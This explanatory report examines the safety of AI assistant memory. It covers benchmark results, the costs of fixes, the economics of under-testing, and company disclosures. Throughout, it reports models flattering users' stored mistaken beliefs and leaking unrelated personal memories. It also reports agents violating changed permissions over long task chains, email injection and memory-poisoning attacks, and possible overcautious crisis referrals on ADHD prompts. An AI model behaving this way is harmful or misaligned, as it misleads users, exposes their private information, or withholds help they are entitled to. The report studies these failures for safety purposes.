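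On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation, and between 18% and 41% of the time when it had a memory system's notes instead. On science and medicine, the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. This is probably because the software saves what the user said and drops the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or argued against it. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42% to 7%, because the admission was the user's own statement and the software saved it.

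When the user's stored view was correct, memory had the opposite effect, correcting between 72% and 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions. Memory made the models follow the user's view, so their accuracy depended on whether that view was correct.

Users may not notice when an assistant with memory begins to repeat their mistakes back to them. In Google DeepMind's trial, memory barely changed how people rated a chatbot, but ratings of closeness and usefulness wouldn't reveal this problem.

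### What the repairs cost

The simplest fix is to show the model fewer memories. PersistBench tested a filter that keeps only memories close in meaning to the question. At its strictest, the filter eliminated leakage and cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but mostly by withholding memories altogether. The model then failed to use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%. When a second model chose the memories, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, sycophancy barely changed, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

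In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (August 2026), Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues kept all the memories and changed only their layout. Assistants commonly present memories to the model as one flat list. The researchers had a model sort the list under headings such as health, finance and education, and let it add others when none fitted. In tests on seven models using PersistBench, this reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points and slightly reduced failures to use helpful memories. The lists were short, however, and sorting may work less well for someone with hundreds of memories.

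Sycophancy stayed at about 95%. Headings can't do much to reduce it, because a user's mistaken belief is usually about the same subject as the question. For example, a user's belief that a certain stock can't lose money would be under "finance", and so would her questions about investing.

The most promising fix for sycophancy is to change what the software saves. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41% to 13%, and the model became slightly better at recalling facts. Their summaries had no way to update old information, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew. OpenAI's dreaming also writes summaries and does update them, but it is unclear whether it preserves the assistant's corrections.

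Warnings take less computation, since they add only a sentence or two to the input. Xiang and colleagues told models to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores by 13% to 21% on tasks that called for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10% to 28% compared with doing nothing.

Guo and colleagues used a more targeted warning for harmful requests. Their software first looks for memories that could make a request seem acceptable, then reminds the model not to accept the request because of them. With two of the three memory systems they tried, GPT-4o mini gave fewer harmful answers than it did without memory. But the version without memory got no reminder, so some of the improvement may come simply from mentioning safety.

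| Repair | Effect on safety | Effect on usefulness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter for similar memories | Leakage 50% → 0%; sycophancy 88% → 14% | Missed helpful memories 20% → 97% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Second model chooses the memories | Leakage 50% → 31%; sycophancy almost unchanged | Missed helpful memories 19% → 27% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Memories sorted under headings | Leakage down 8.8 points; sycophancy 96.5% → about 95% | Missed helpful memories 23% → 21% | Hannoon and colleagues |
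| Summaries of both sides | Moral sycophancy 41% → 13% | Correct recall 74% → 76% | Bensal and colleagues |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | Moral sycophancy 41% → 27% | Correct recall 74% → 73% | Bensal and colleagues |
| Reminder about harmful requests | Harmful answers 28–30% → 19–24% | Little change in two systems; clearly worse in A-Mem | Guo and colleagues |

A company would have to measure both the risks and the benefits of memory to choose well. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers evaluate filters that decide what an assistant stores on both safety and how much of the value of personalization they preserve.

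### When memory makes an answer safer

Some answers are dangerous only for certain people. Advice on fasting may be fine for a healthy adult but harmful to someone with an eating disorder, and an assistant with no information about the user can't tell which one is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to general questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated the answers as safe, at 5 out of 7, when it had no information about the user. It rated the same answers at 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of debt, illness and isolation together.

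In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar gap in real conversations. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A judge model rated about one in five of these health conversations as high-risk when it saw each one on its own. When the judge was also given the health information each person had revealed in earlier chats, it rated about one in four of the conversations that had seemed safe as unsafe for the person asking.

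In most of the harmful cases, the information ChatGPT needed was already in the user's history. That is a strong argument for memory, or at least for a safety check that uses it. But the study didn't compare users with memory on to users with it off, so it shows only that memory might have prevented the harm. The ratings also came from an AI model rather than doctors.

Giving a model the relevant facts about the user seems to improve safety. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compared eight models that can process images, with and without the user's background, and all eight scored higher on all five measures of safety when they had it. The comparison somewhat favors memory, because one of the two measures with the largest gains was how well the answer fitted the user's situation, which a model can hardly judge without being told. But when Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five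 facts about the user to each question, even facts that professionals considered important for safety didn't fully close the gap in ratings.

An assistant also has to bring up the right fact at the right time. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the words "macaron" and "tree nut" have little in common, so a search for similar text doesn't find the allergy, and the assistant provides the recipe. If the user asks what she is allergic to, it answers correctly, which may convince her that she can rely on it.

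The researchers built 125 tests of this kind. When they gave GPT-5 mini the crucial fact directly, it answered 84% of the questions correctly. When a memory system had to find the fact first, the best of six systems scored 14.4%, although the systems could recall 76% to 100% of the facts on request. Keeping a profile of the user always in view raised the score to 68.8%.

This makes choosing a fix harder. A filter that admits only memories similar to the question will tend to exclude the tree-nut allergy along with the mistaken beliefs. A profile that is always in the model's context keeps the allergy available, but PersistBench found so much leakage and sycophancy with that arrangement. One compromise would be to keep a short list of medical and other safety-critical facts in context and search for everything else. Li and colleagues leave open how software should decide which facts belong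 on that list.

Assistants that run on a phone may also have to compress past conversations to save space, and they can lose important facts when they do. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated users who mentioned facts such as a drug allergy or a medication in passing. With its full memory, a small model recalled the facts 97% of the time. After its memory was compressed to a fifth of the size, it recalled them at most 1% of the time. In 99% of the failures, the model asked the user for the missing information instead of making something up, which is much safer. The researchers recommend storing important facts separately, where compression can't remove them.

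Even the right memory can lead to bad advice if the model applies it too broadly. *PReMind* (2026) gives the example of a man with a latex allergy who has cut himself. One version of a model told his friend to use a non-latex plaster, while another told the friend to avoid all adhesive plasters, even though many contain no latex.

Memories of a crisis also go out of date. An assistant that remembers a user's recent crisis can respond more carefully to an ambiguous message, but if it still offers emergency advice months later, it may be ignoring her recovery. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates mental health support by whether advice lags behind a user's recovery, fits it or runs ahead of it. Its system moves a user to the next stage only after she shows signs of improvement in two separate messages, and returns her to the first stage after any new crisis.

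## Why might a company test memory too little?

Finding failures like these takes time and money, and a company that cares only about profit will look for them only if it expects to save more than it spends. It saves money only on harm it would have had to pay for, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. For society, a test is worth running if the harm it is expected to prevent, to the company or anyone else, exceeds the cost of the test and any delay. A company can therefore have sound business reasons to skip a worthwhile test.

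As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new version of memory has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. A test that would catch the flaw costs $300,000, including the cost of delaying the release. On average, the test prevents $1 million of harm, so society gains $700,000 from it. But if the company would bear only 20% of the harm, the test saves the company only $200,000 on average. Running the test would leave the company $100,000 worse off, so the company skips it.

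If *p* is the chance of the flaw, *H* the harm, *s* the company's share of the harm and *C* the cost of the test, then:

the company tests if s × p × H > C

society gains if p × H > C

| Share of the harm the company bears | Its expected saving | What it does about the $300,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | Skips it |
| 20% | $200,000 | Skips it |
| 30% | $300,000 | Breaks even |
| 50% | $500,000 | Runs it |
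| 150% | $1.5 million | Runs it, and would pay for tests that cost more than the harm they prevent |

With a 20% share, the company tests too little whenever a test for this flaw costs between $200,000 and $1 million. It would also turn down a $2 million test, but that would be the right decision for everyone.

The last row is possible because when customers leave for a rival after a scandal, the company loses sales but society loses little. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of Audi, whose American sales fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves, although there may have been no mechanical fault. A company that fears such a reaction might test too much. Delay has the opposite effect. If a month's delay sends new users to a competitor, the company loses all the income from them, while the users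 lose only the difference between the two products.

### Quick benefits and slow harms

A product team can see within weeks whether a new version of memory brings more people back. If the same version slowly makes someone more confident in a bad investment, the harm may take a year to appear, and it won't be in the usage data.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker has limited attention, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes the best contract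 is a fixed salary with no bonus.

An AI company that promotes people for raising user retention could test memory less than its own leaders would want, even if it expected to pay for all the harm. An engineer who spends a week improving recall may have a gain to show her manager, but if she spends the week looking for harmful uses of old memories, she may have only a reason to postpone the launch.

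With memory, harmful behavior may itself improve the metric a company tracks, which would be a worse problem than neglect. An assistant that sides with a user might bring her back more often because it flatters her. An A/B test that measured only retention would then favor the more harmful version. It is uncertain whether this happens with memory, since the public trials found that memory barely changed how people rated a chatbot.

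Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. An AI company can do this by giving safety testing to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on usage. That protects the testers' time, but it doesn't change how much of the harm the company bears. Leaders who expect the company to bear only 20% of that harm may still give the team too small a budget or release the product against its advice.

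Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI systems can do and what people have the resources to check to grow, until releasing unchecked systems becomes "privately rational". They note that the first AI products to become popular had output people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Memory makes chat harder to check, because a user can't tell whether the assistant would have given her different advice about her marriage without its notes on her last three arguments. Their theory is about AI in general, and they don't measure how much any company tests.

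A user who knows that an assistant gave her bad advice may still not know that memory was responsible. To find out, she would have to find the stored text that influenced the answer and work out what the assistant would have written without it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* is about relationships in which people can't reconstruct their full history with an AI system without its help. An export of the user's data would help, but it might not record which memories the software retrieved for a particular reply.

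Kasneci and Kasneci give another reason complaints may come late. People rely on a system more after each satisfactory answer, and severe failures may be too rare to correct their trust. They call the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". If they are right, a company could have very satisfied users for years before it learned of a serious fault.

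### Safety that buyers can't see

Companies would have a good reason to test if customers could see how safe each product was and would pay more for safer ones. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of injuries. Informed buyers would pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer would add it even if no court could hold the company liable for injuries.

Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, show how a company can lose its incentive to be careful when buyers can't observe its precautions. Buyers pay a price based on how careful they expect the company to be, so extra care raises its costs without raising its price. If the company also pays nothing when someone gets hurt, its most profitable choice is the minimum level of care. Sensible buyers expect this and pay only what a minimally safe product is worth to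 them.

Customers can try the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude in an afternoon, but they can't see how many test histories each company used or what it did about the failures. A company with good results could publish them in a system card. In the simplest theory of disclosure, the safest company publishes first, the next safest follows to avoid looking like the worst, and so on until only the least safe has nothing to gain by publishing. This requires publishing to be free and the results to be believable. When publishing is expensive, companies with mediocre results stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart from those with terrible ones.

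A rule requiring AI companies to publish the results of every memory test could lead them to run fewer tests, unless the rule also specified which tests to run. Daughety and Reinganum cite earlier work showing that mandatory disclosure can discourage a company from learning about its product.

Competition on safety also depends on how easily customers can replace one product with another. In Daughety and Reinganum's model of companies that invest in visible safety before they start selling, a monopolist invests too little, and so do two competing companies unless customers consider their products perfect substitutes. With three or more companies and very similar products, they may invest too much because each tries to take customers from the others. Memory makes assistants less interchangeable for existing users, and the resulting switching costs make those users less likely to leave. This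 pushes companies towards too little testing even if customers can see how safe each product is.

### Why testing memory is expensive

Testing costs more when it has to rule out rarer failures, because it takes more conversations. If an assistant fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls below 5% at about 30,000 conversations, so a company needs that many without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. If one conversation fails, the company needs about 47,000 in total, with no other failures.

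Even a good product will often miss this standard. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure.

For an assistant without memory, the same 30,000 conversations could represent every user. With memory, the results for a healthy student may not be a good guide to the results for someone with debts and an eating disorder. Testing separately for 50 kinds of user would take 1.5 million failure-free conversations. If a person needed five minutes to judge each one, the judging would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 people working full time for a year. Some tests also need a long series of conversations to produce a single result, because the failure develops as the software rewrites its memories.

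A company can reduce the number by accepting less certainty about some users or some failures.

| What the company wants to establish with 95% confidence | Failure-free conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 for users as a whole | 30,000 |
| Failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 kinds of user | 1.5 million |
| The same for each of 5 high-risk groups, and for everyone else together | 180,000 |
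| Failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 for each of 50 kinds of user | 150,000 |

A random sample of all users gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate but can miss a problem in a small group. If 2% of users have a particular illness, about 600 of 30,000 sampled conversations will be theirs. If none of those 600 contains a failure, the company can conclude only that the group's failure rate is probably below 1 in 200. It makes sense to sample more heavily from the groups that a failure would hurt most, and to accept a higher failure rate for mild problems such as an unwanted mention of someone's hometown.

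Simulated users are cheaper. One model can invent a person's history and write her messages, while another judges the replies, so a company can run a year of conversations overnight. But simulations are better at finding failures than at showing how rare they are, because 30,000 conversations without a failure establish a low failure rate only for people who behave like the simulated users. For example, a simulated user might always state an allergy clearly, while real users mention it once in a complaint about a restaurant. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the systems may miss the same errors.

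Monitoring after release gives a company real conversations to study. A service with 100 million conversations a day could release a new version to 1% of its users and collect a million by the next morning. The company still needs a way to spot the failures. If its software recognizes only half of them, the company needs twice as many conversations for the same assurance, which is easy at this scale. If the software doesn't recognize a kind of failure at all, more data won't help. Users also bear the risk while the company is learning, and harms that take months to develop won't appear in the first week.

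With these methods, a useful test can cost much less than running 1.5 million conversations. A company that runs a well-chosen smaller test instead of the largest one may still be testing enough.

### Why reputation might be enough

Polinsky and Shavell argue that companies selling popular products have strong reasons to make them safe even without the threat of lawsuits. Journalists and regulators watch widely used products, and large companies have more sales to lose. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty others ill. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. It recovered to 24% within months, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. ChatGPT is so widely used that it should get at least as much attention as these products did.

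The basic theory of reputation comes from Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. A company with a good name can always make a quick profit by cutting quality before its customers notice. To resist, it has to earn enough from its good name in the future. If *c* is the cost of a high-quality product, *c₀* is the cost of the worst product it could sell and *r* is the interest rate between purchases, the price has to be at least:

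price = c + r(c − c₀)

Suppose a company could save $1 a month per subscriber by cutting its safety work, and the interest rate is 1% a month. If customers would notice after one month, the prospect of losing a profit of one cent per subscriber per month is enough to deter the company. If they would take two years to notice, the profit at stake must be about 27 cents. If the poor quality had only a 2% chance of being discovered each month, it would have to be 50 cents. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of quality that is hard to detect even after purchase.

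Even 50 cents is small compared with the $10 monthly margin in the earlier subscription example. Reputation could therefore discipline a profitable company even if its customers are slow to notice problems, as long as they leave once they do. In Shapiro's model, the company loses all its profit once its reputation collapses, but an AI company might lose only a small fraction of its subscribers.

In the same example, each subscriber is worth $250 in future income. If a flaw has a 1% chance of existing, a $300,000 test pays for itself once exposure of the flaw would cost the company $30 million, the equivalent of losing 120,000 subscribers. For a company with ten million subscribers, that is 1.2%.

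In the earlier example, memory raises a subscriber's value to about $286, so the prospect of losing 105,000 subscribers is enough to justify the test. But the attachment that makes subscribers worth more may also keep them from leaving after a safety scandal. In this example, the two effects cancel out if memory makes subscribers 12.5% less likely to leave. If the reduction is larger, the company would lose less money from a scandal than it would without memory, even though each subscriber is worth more.

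OpenAI has less to lose when a free user quits than when a subscriber does, because it earns very little from showing ads to each free user. The loss is larger if the user would later have subscribed or persuades others to leave.

Word of mouth can help better companies even when individual customers are poor judges of quality. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that these companies end up with more customers, because fewer people leave dissatisfied and recommendations bring in new ones. But a user whose assistant keeps agreeing with her may not be dissatisfied. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) also concludes that reputation works imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

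Polinsky and Shavell accept that sales may barely fall when harm is rare, hard to trace to the product, or many years away. Their examples of strong market reactions mostly involve sudden events that were easy to report.

Business buyers may be better than consumers at spotting problems that develop slowly. A bank choosing an assistant for 10,000 employees can run its own tests on several products, demand to see each company's test results and threaten not to renew. Its tests might also protect consumers who use the same model. But a bank will care most about leaks of confidential data and wrong answers about its accounts, and much less about whether the assistant flatters lonely people. Each buyer also has a reason to let others pay for the testing, since a safer model benefits all of them.

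### Does liability fill the gap?

The law can raise a company's share of the harm by making it compensate the people it hurts. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Daughety and Reinganum find that when buyers and courts can't observe a company's care, strict liability usually gives better results than no liability, because the company saves money by preventing accidents. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale, which matters for a product that companies monitor after release.

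Even partial liability can change a company's decision about testing. In the opening example, the company would break even on the test if it bore 30% of the harm instead of 20%.

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that this benefit is worth the cost for most popular products. For every dollar injured customers receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell also cite studies that found no clear safety benefit. For example, small-aircraft manufacturers' liability and defense costs rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but researchers could not attribute any decline in the rate of fatal accidents to the increase.

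Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that there are few such studies and that they cover unusual products. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, must prevent crashes to have a working product, so lawsuits may add little to its incentives. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a study of car safety, which found that liability had contributed to most of the improvements it examined, and interviews in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did. The executives also found it hard to tell from court decisions what they should change.

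Goldberg and Zipursky's strongest point is that the market can react too late to prevent much of the harm. Defective Firestone tires, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits can also uncover facts that journalists and regulators need, so the reputation effects Polinsky and Shavell describe may depend partly on the liability they would remove.

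For memory, liability has the same weakness as reputation. A court can't easily award damages if nobody can show that a stored note caused the harm. Polinsky and Shavell observe that courts, like customers, can be misled when they lack information about a precaution's benefits. Liability is likely to work best when memory causes a specific injury and there is a clear record of it, as when an assistant that knows about a user's nut allergy recommends almond flour. It will probably be much less effective against an assistant that gradually makes a user more certain of her mistakes.

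### What evidence would favor each side?

The two arguments lead to different expectations about what companies and customers will do.

| What to observe | If companies under-test | If their incentives are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers after a publicized memory failure | Few leave, especially among those with many stored memories | Enough leave to cost the company more than better testing would have |
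| Choice of tests | Much more work on sudden, embarrassing failures than on equally harmful slow ones | Effort follows the expected harm, including harm that users don't notice |
| Business and consumer products | Weaker tests for consumers, even for risks that are as serious for them | Similar tests for similar risks |
| A version that raises retention but does badly on safety tests | The company releases it anyway | The company delays or changes it |
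| Tests the company decided not to run | Some would have prevented more harm than they cost | They cost more than the harm they could have prevented |

Records of tests that a company rejected would be the most direct evidence that commercial incentives led it to test memory too little, because they could show what it knew about the risk and the price of the tests. A single reckless launch would be weaker evidence, since a company with good incentives can still make a bad decision. If few customers left after a failure, that would also be hard to interpret, because those who stayed might have been locked in or might have judged correctly that the company had fixed the problem.

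A change in the law could provide a natural experiment. If one large state made AI companies pay for more of the harm caused by memory, and they responded by adding tests that cost less than the harm they prevented, that would suggest they had been testing too little before. Comparing users inside and outside the state might miss the effect, because a company that improves its memory system for one state will probably release the improvement everywhere. Comparing companies with many customers in that state to companies with few would work better.

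## What do companies test when memory is switched on?

Outsiders can see only the safety tests that companies publish. The clearest test of memory's effect would be to send the same request to the same model twice, once with a user's stored memories and once without. OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 memory upgrade doesn't include a safety test of this kind. The company has published tests of how well memory works, and of a separate system that carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. Anthropic has said it tested Claude's memory for several kinds of harm, but it gave no scores.

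### OpenAI's three measures of good memory

When OpenAI announced dreaming in June 2026, it said good memory should carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current. It tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of its memory for paying users on all three. It reports that the 2026 version was better at recalling facts and applying preferences, and much better at questions whose correct answers change over time.

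None of these is a measure of safety, though the second comes close, since OpenAI's examples of a preference include "don't bring up Stan again". A small change would turn some of the tests into safety tests. One checks whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. If the user had a nut allergy instead, the same test would show whether memory prevents an injury. OpenAI may have included such cases, but it doesn't report them separately, so a good overall result could hide failures on the few facts that matter most.

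The recall test detects when a model forgets a user's camera, but not when it mentions her divorce in response to a question about a spreadsheet. To detect that, a company also needs questions the model should answer without using its memories. The PersistBench results showed that a model can use memories well and still be highly sycophantic, so a higher score on OpenAI's measures doesn't imply a safer assistant.

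OpenAI's help article on memory explains the settings but describes no tests. According to the article, the newer memory system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and OpenAI tells those customers not to enter patients' health information when using it, because its health privacy agreement with them doesn't cover the feature. OpenAI only warns ordinary users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory. Privacy law is enough to explain the extra caution with healthcare customers, so it isn't a sign that OpenAI found memory unsafe in hospitals.

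### Warnings that carry over between chats

Three weeks before it announced dreaming, OpenAI published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes a system that looks across conversations specifically for safety. The system uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. Suppose a man writes one evening that he wants to hurt a former colleague, then opens a new chat the next day and asks how to find someone's home address. The request for an address looks ordinary by itself, but a note about the first conversation gives the model a reason to refuse.

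A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It says they are not meant for personalization or long-term memory.

OpenAI tested the system on simulated high-risk situations, some of which developed over several conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses across conversations improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. But the rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so in the harm-to-others cases it must have started at 66% or less if the increase was relative, or 48% or less if it was in percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing to give the intended safe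 response in at least a third of these deliberately difficult cases.

OpenAI also checked the notes themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score deserves more attention because a factual mistake could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as dangerous. In everyday chats, the company found no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes.

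OpenAI can compare a model with and without information from earlier conversations, and it has published the results for one kind of stored note, the safety summary. Those results can't replace a test of ordinary memory, because safety summaries are meant to make the model more careful. An ordinary memory, such as a user's belief that a stock can't lose money, may make it less careful.

### Long conversations and persistent agents

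System cards used to rely mainly on fixed prompts and dialogues. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated conversations that change with the model's answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, uses them to test for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra did better than its predecessor on all three. These tests can catch a conversation that slowly goes wrong, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention giving the simulated users stored memories from other conversations.

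OpenAI also tested Astra on ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence, with and without safety signals from earlier chats. It runs its main benchmark of difficult conversations on the model alone, without ChatGPT's safeguards. This is a sensible way to test the model's own behavior, but it doesn't show how the model behaves once ChatGPT adds a page of notes about the user, unless the test conversations already contained such notes.

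Memory doesn't appear in any heading in the card's first nine sections, though a test under one of those headings could still have used it. OpenAI has continued to revise its tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

The most relevant numbers in the Astra card are in an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. In one test, an agent completes an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. Its permissions often change along the way without the user pointing this out. Violations occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of those with ten, though none was severe.

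OpenAI's examples of a moderate violation include carrying information between unrelated tasks, which closely resembles the leakage that PersistBench measured in chat. The violation rate roughly doubled as the agent's history got longer. It may not keep rising at that pace, and giving the model more time to reason improved results on longer chains. But a chain of 12 tasks is short compared with a year of someone's conversations, so the trend is a good reason to test much longer histories.

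Another danger is that an outsider plants text that the system stores and later treats as reliable. Kasneci and Kasneci list this kind of poisoning among the main risks of persistent memory, along with leaks of private information. They recommend testing long sequences of conversations, and stopping memory updates when a danger builds up.

OpenAI tested dots in 100 simulated runs. In each run, the agent received 500 emails, 166 of them malicious, and no attack succeeded. OpenAI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such runs would fail. In a second test, an attacking model improved its emails over 2,638 attempts, also without success. Each attempt faced an agent with no trace of the earlier attacks, so only the first test could have caught an attack that built up over several emails.

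### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving notes about users' health unless they asked it to. This rule covers only what ChatGPT stores, so even a model that followed it could still flatter a user because of a note about her politics. Dash and colleagues' analysis suggests that ChatGPT didn't follow the rule consistently.

Anthropic addressed the assistant's behavior more directly when it extended Claude's memory to individual subscribers in October 2025. It said it had tested the feature on sensitive well-being topics to see whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating, or help people get around its safeguards. The tests revealed responses that needed improvement, and Anthropic adjusted how memory worked.

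PersistBench and PS-Bench examined much the same questions a few months later. Anthropic's account is good evidence that at least one company looked for such problems before a launch and changed its product because of what it found. But the account includes no scores or examples, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were or how many remained. The results are also from an older memory system, which Anthropic tested in 2025 and replaced in July 2026.

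Google said it had extensively tested Personal Intelligence before launching it in January 2026, and it told users which mistakes to expect. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that he loves golf, when he is there because his son plays. It might also miss a change such as a divorce. These warnings help users more than a general assurance of safety, but Google didn't say how often the mistakes occurred.

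| Company | Publication | Date | What it tested beyond a single fresh conversation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memory for individual subscribers | October 2025 | Memory's effect on harmful patterns, over-accommodation and attempts to bypass safeguards | Problems found and memory adjusted; no scores |
| Google | Personal Intelligence | January 2026 | Personalization from connected data | Remaining mistakes described; no rates |
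| OpenAI | Safety summaries | May 2026 | Risks that emerge over several conversations | Safe responses up 39% and 52% |
| OpenAI | Dreaming | June 2026 | Recall, preferences and changes over time | Better on all three; no safety measure |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card | September 2026 | Long simulated conversations; safety signals from earlier chats | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI | Appendix on dots | September 2026 | Chains of 7 or 12 tasks in one environment | Violations in 8.6% and 19.7% of samples, none severe |

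### Unpublished tests

Anthropic described its memory tests in a few sentences of a launch post. Without those sentences, outsiders would not have known about the tests. OpenAI may have similar results that it has never mentioned. It may also have tested ChatGPT with its default settings, which include memory, and not thought it worth mentioning that memory was on.

A company can have good or bad reasons for keeping results private. Detailed results can help people get around a safeguard, or help someone suing the company prove that it knew about a flaw. A company may also think a test that found no difference isn't worth writing up.

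The Astra card had room for an impressive safety result on ordinary memory, if OpenAI had one. The card has about 70 pages before its section on catastrophic risks, and it covers subjects as specialized as whether agents follow instructions they find on a message board. The absence of such a result is weak evidence that OpenAI gave memory a lower priority than the risks of autonomous agents, which may have been a reasonable choice for a model with Astra's hacking ability.

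The spending figures OpenAI has made public don't isolate memory, so they don't show how much it spends on testing whether a stored note makes ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra for misbehavior has a "significant compute cost", but it gives no amount, and that monitoring is for models that use tools. In 2023 it promised safety research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but that promise was for research on controlling future superintelligent systems.

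### Testing ChatGPT from the outside

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, has tested ChatGPT with memory on. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* evaluates the settings and safeguards that OpenAI announced in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly with default settings. On October 8, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

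Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. ChatGPT provided one in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% after. After the launch, it named a hotline less often (23% of cases, down from 33%) but encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult more often (94%, up from 87%). ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and its main failure was in connecting teenagers with help.

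Memory was on in both rounds, so the study doesn't show whether it contributed. The model may also have changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second round, though it isn't clear whether the teen accounts used it.

Teenagers use ChatGPT with memory on, so leaving it on made the tests more realistic. But it also gave ChatGPT some unrealistic histories to draw on, because some test accounts described psychosis, purging and drug use within the same few weeks, which few teenagers do. Those histories may have affected later answers. For example, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't call for any. It may be overcautious about ADHD, or it may have remembered that the same user had recently talked about suicide. Running those 30 prompts on new accounts would help separate the two explanations.

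An account's history may also affect whether parents receive alerts. Testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks triggered four alerts in total. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

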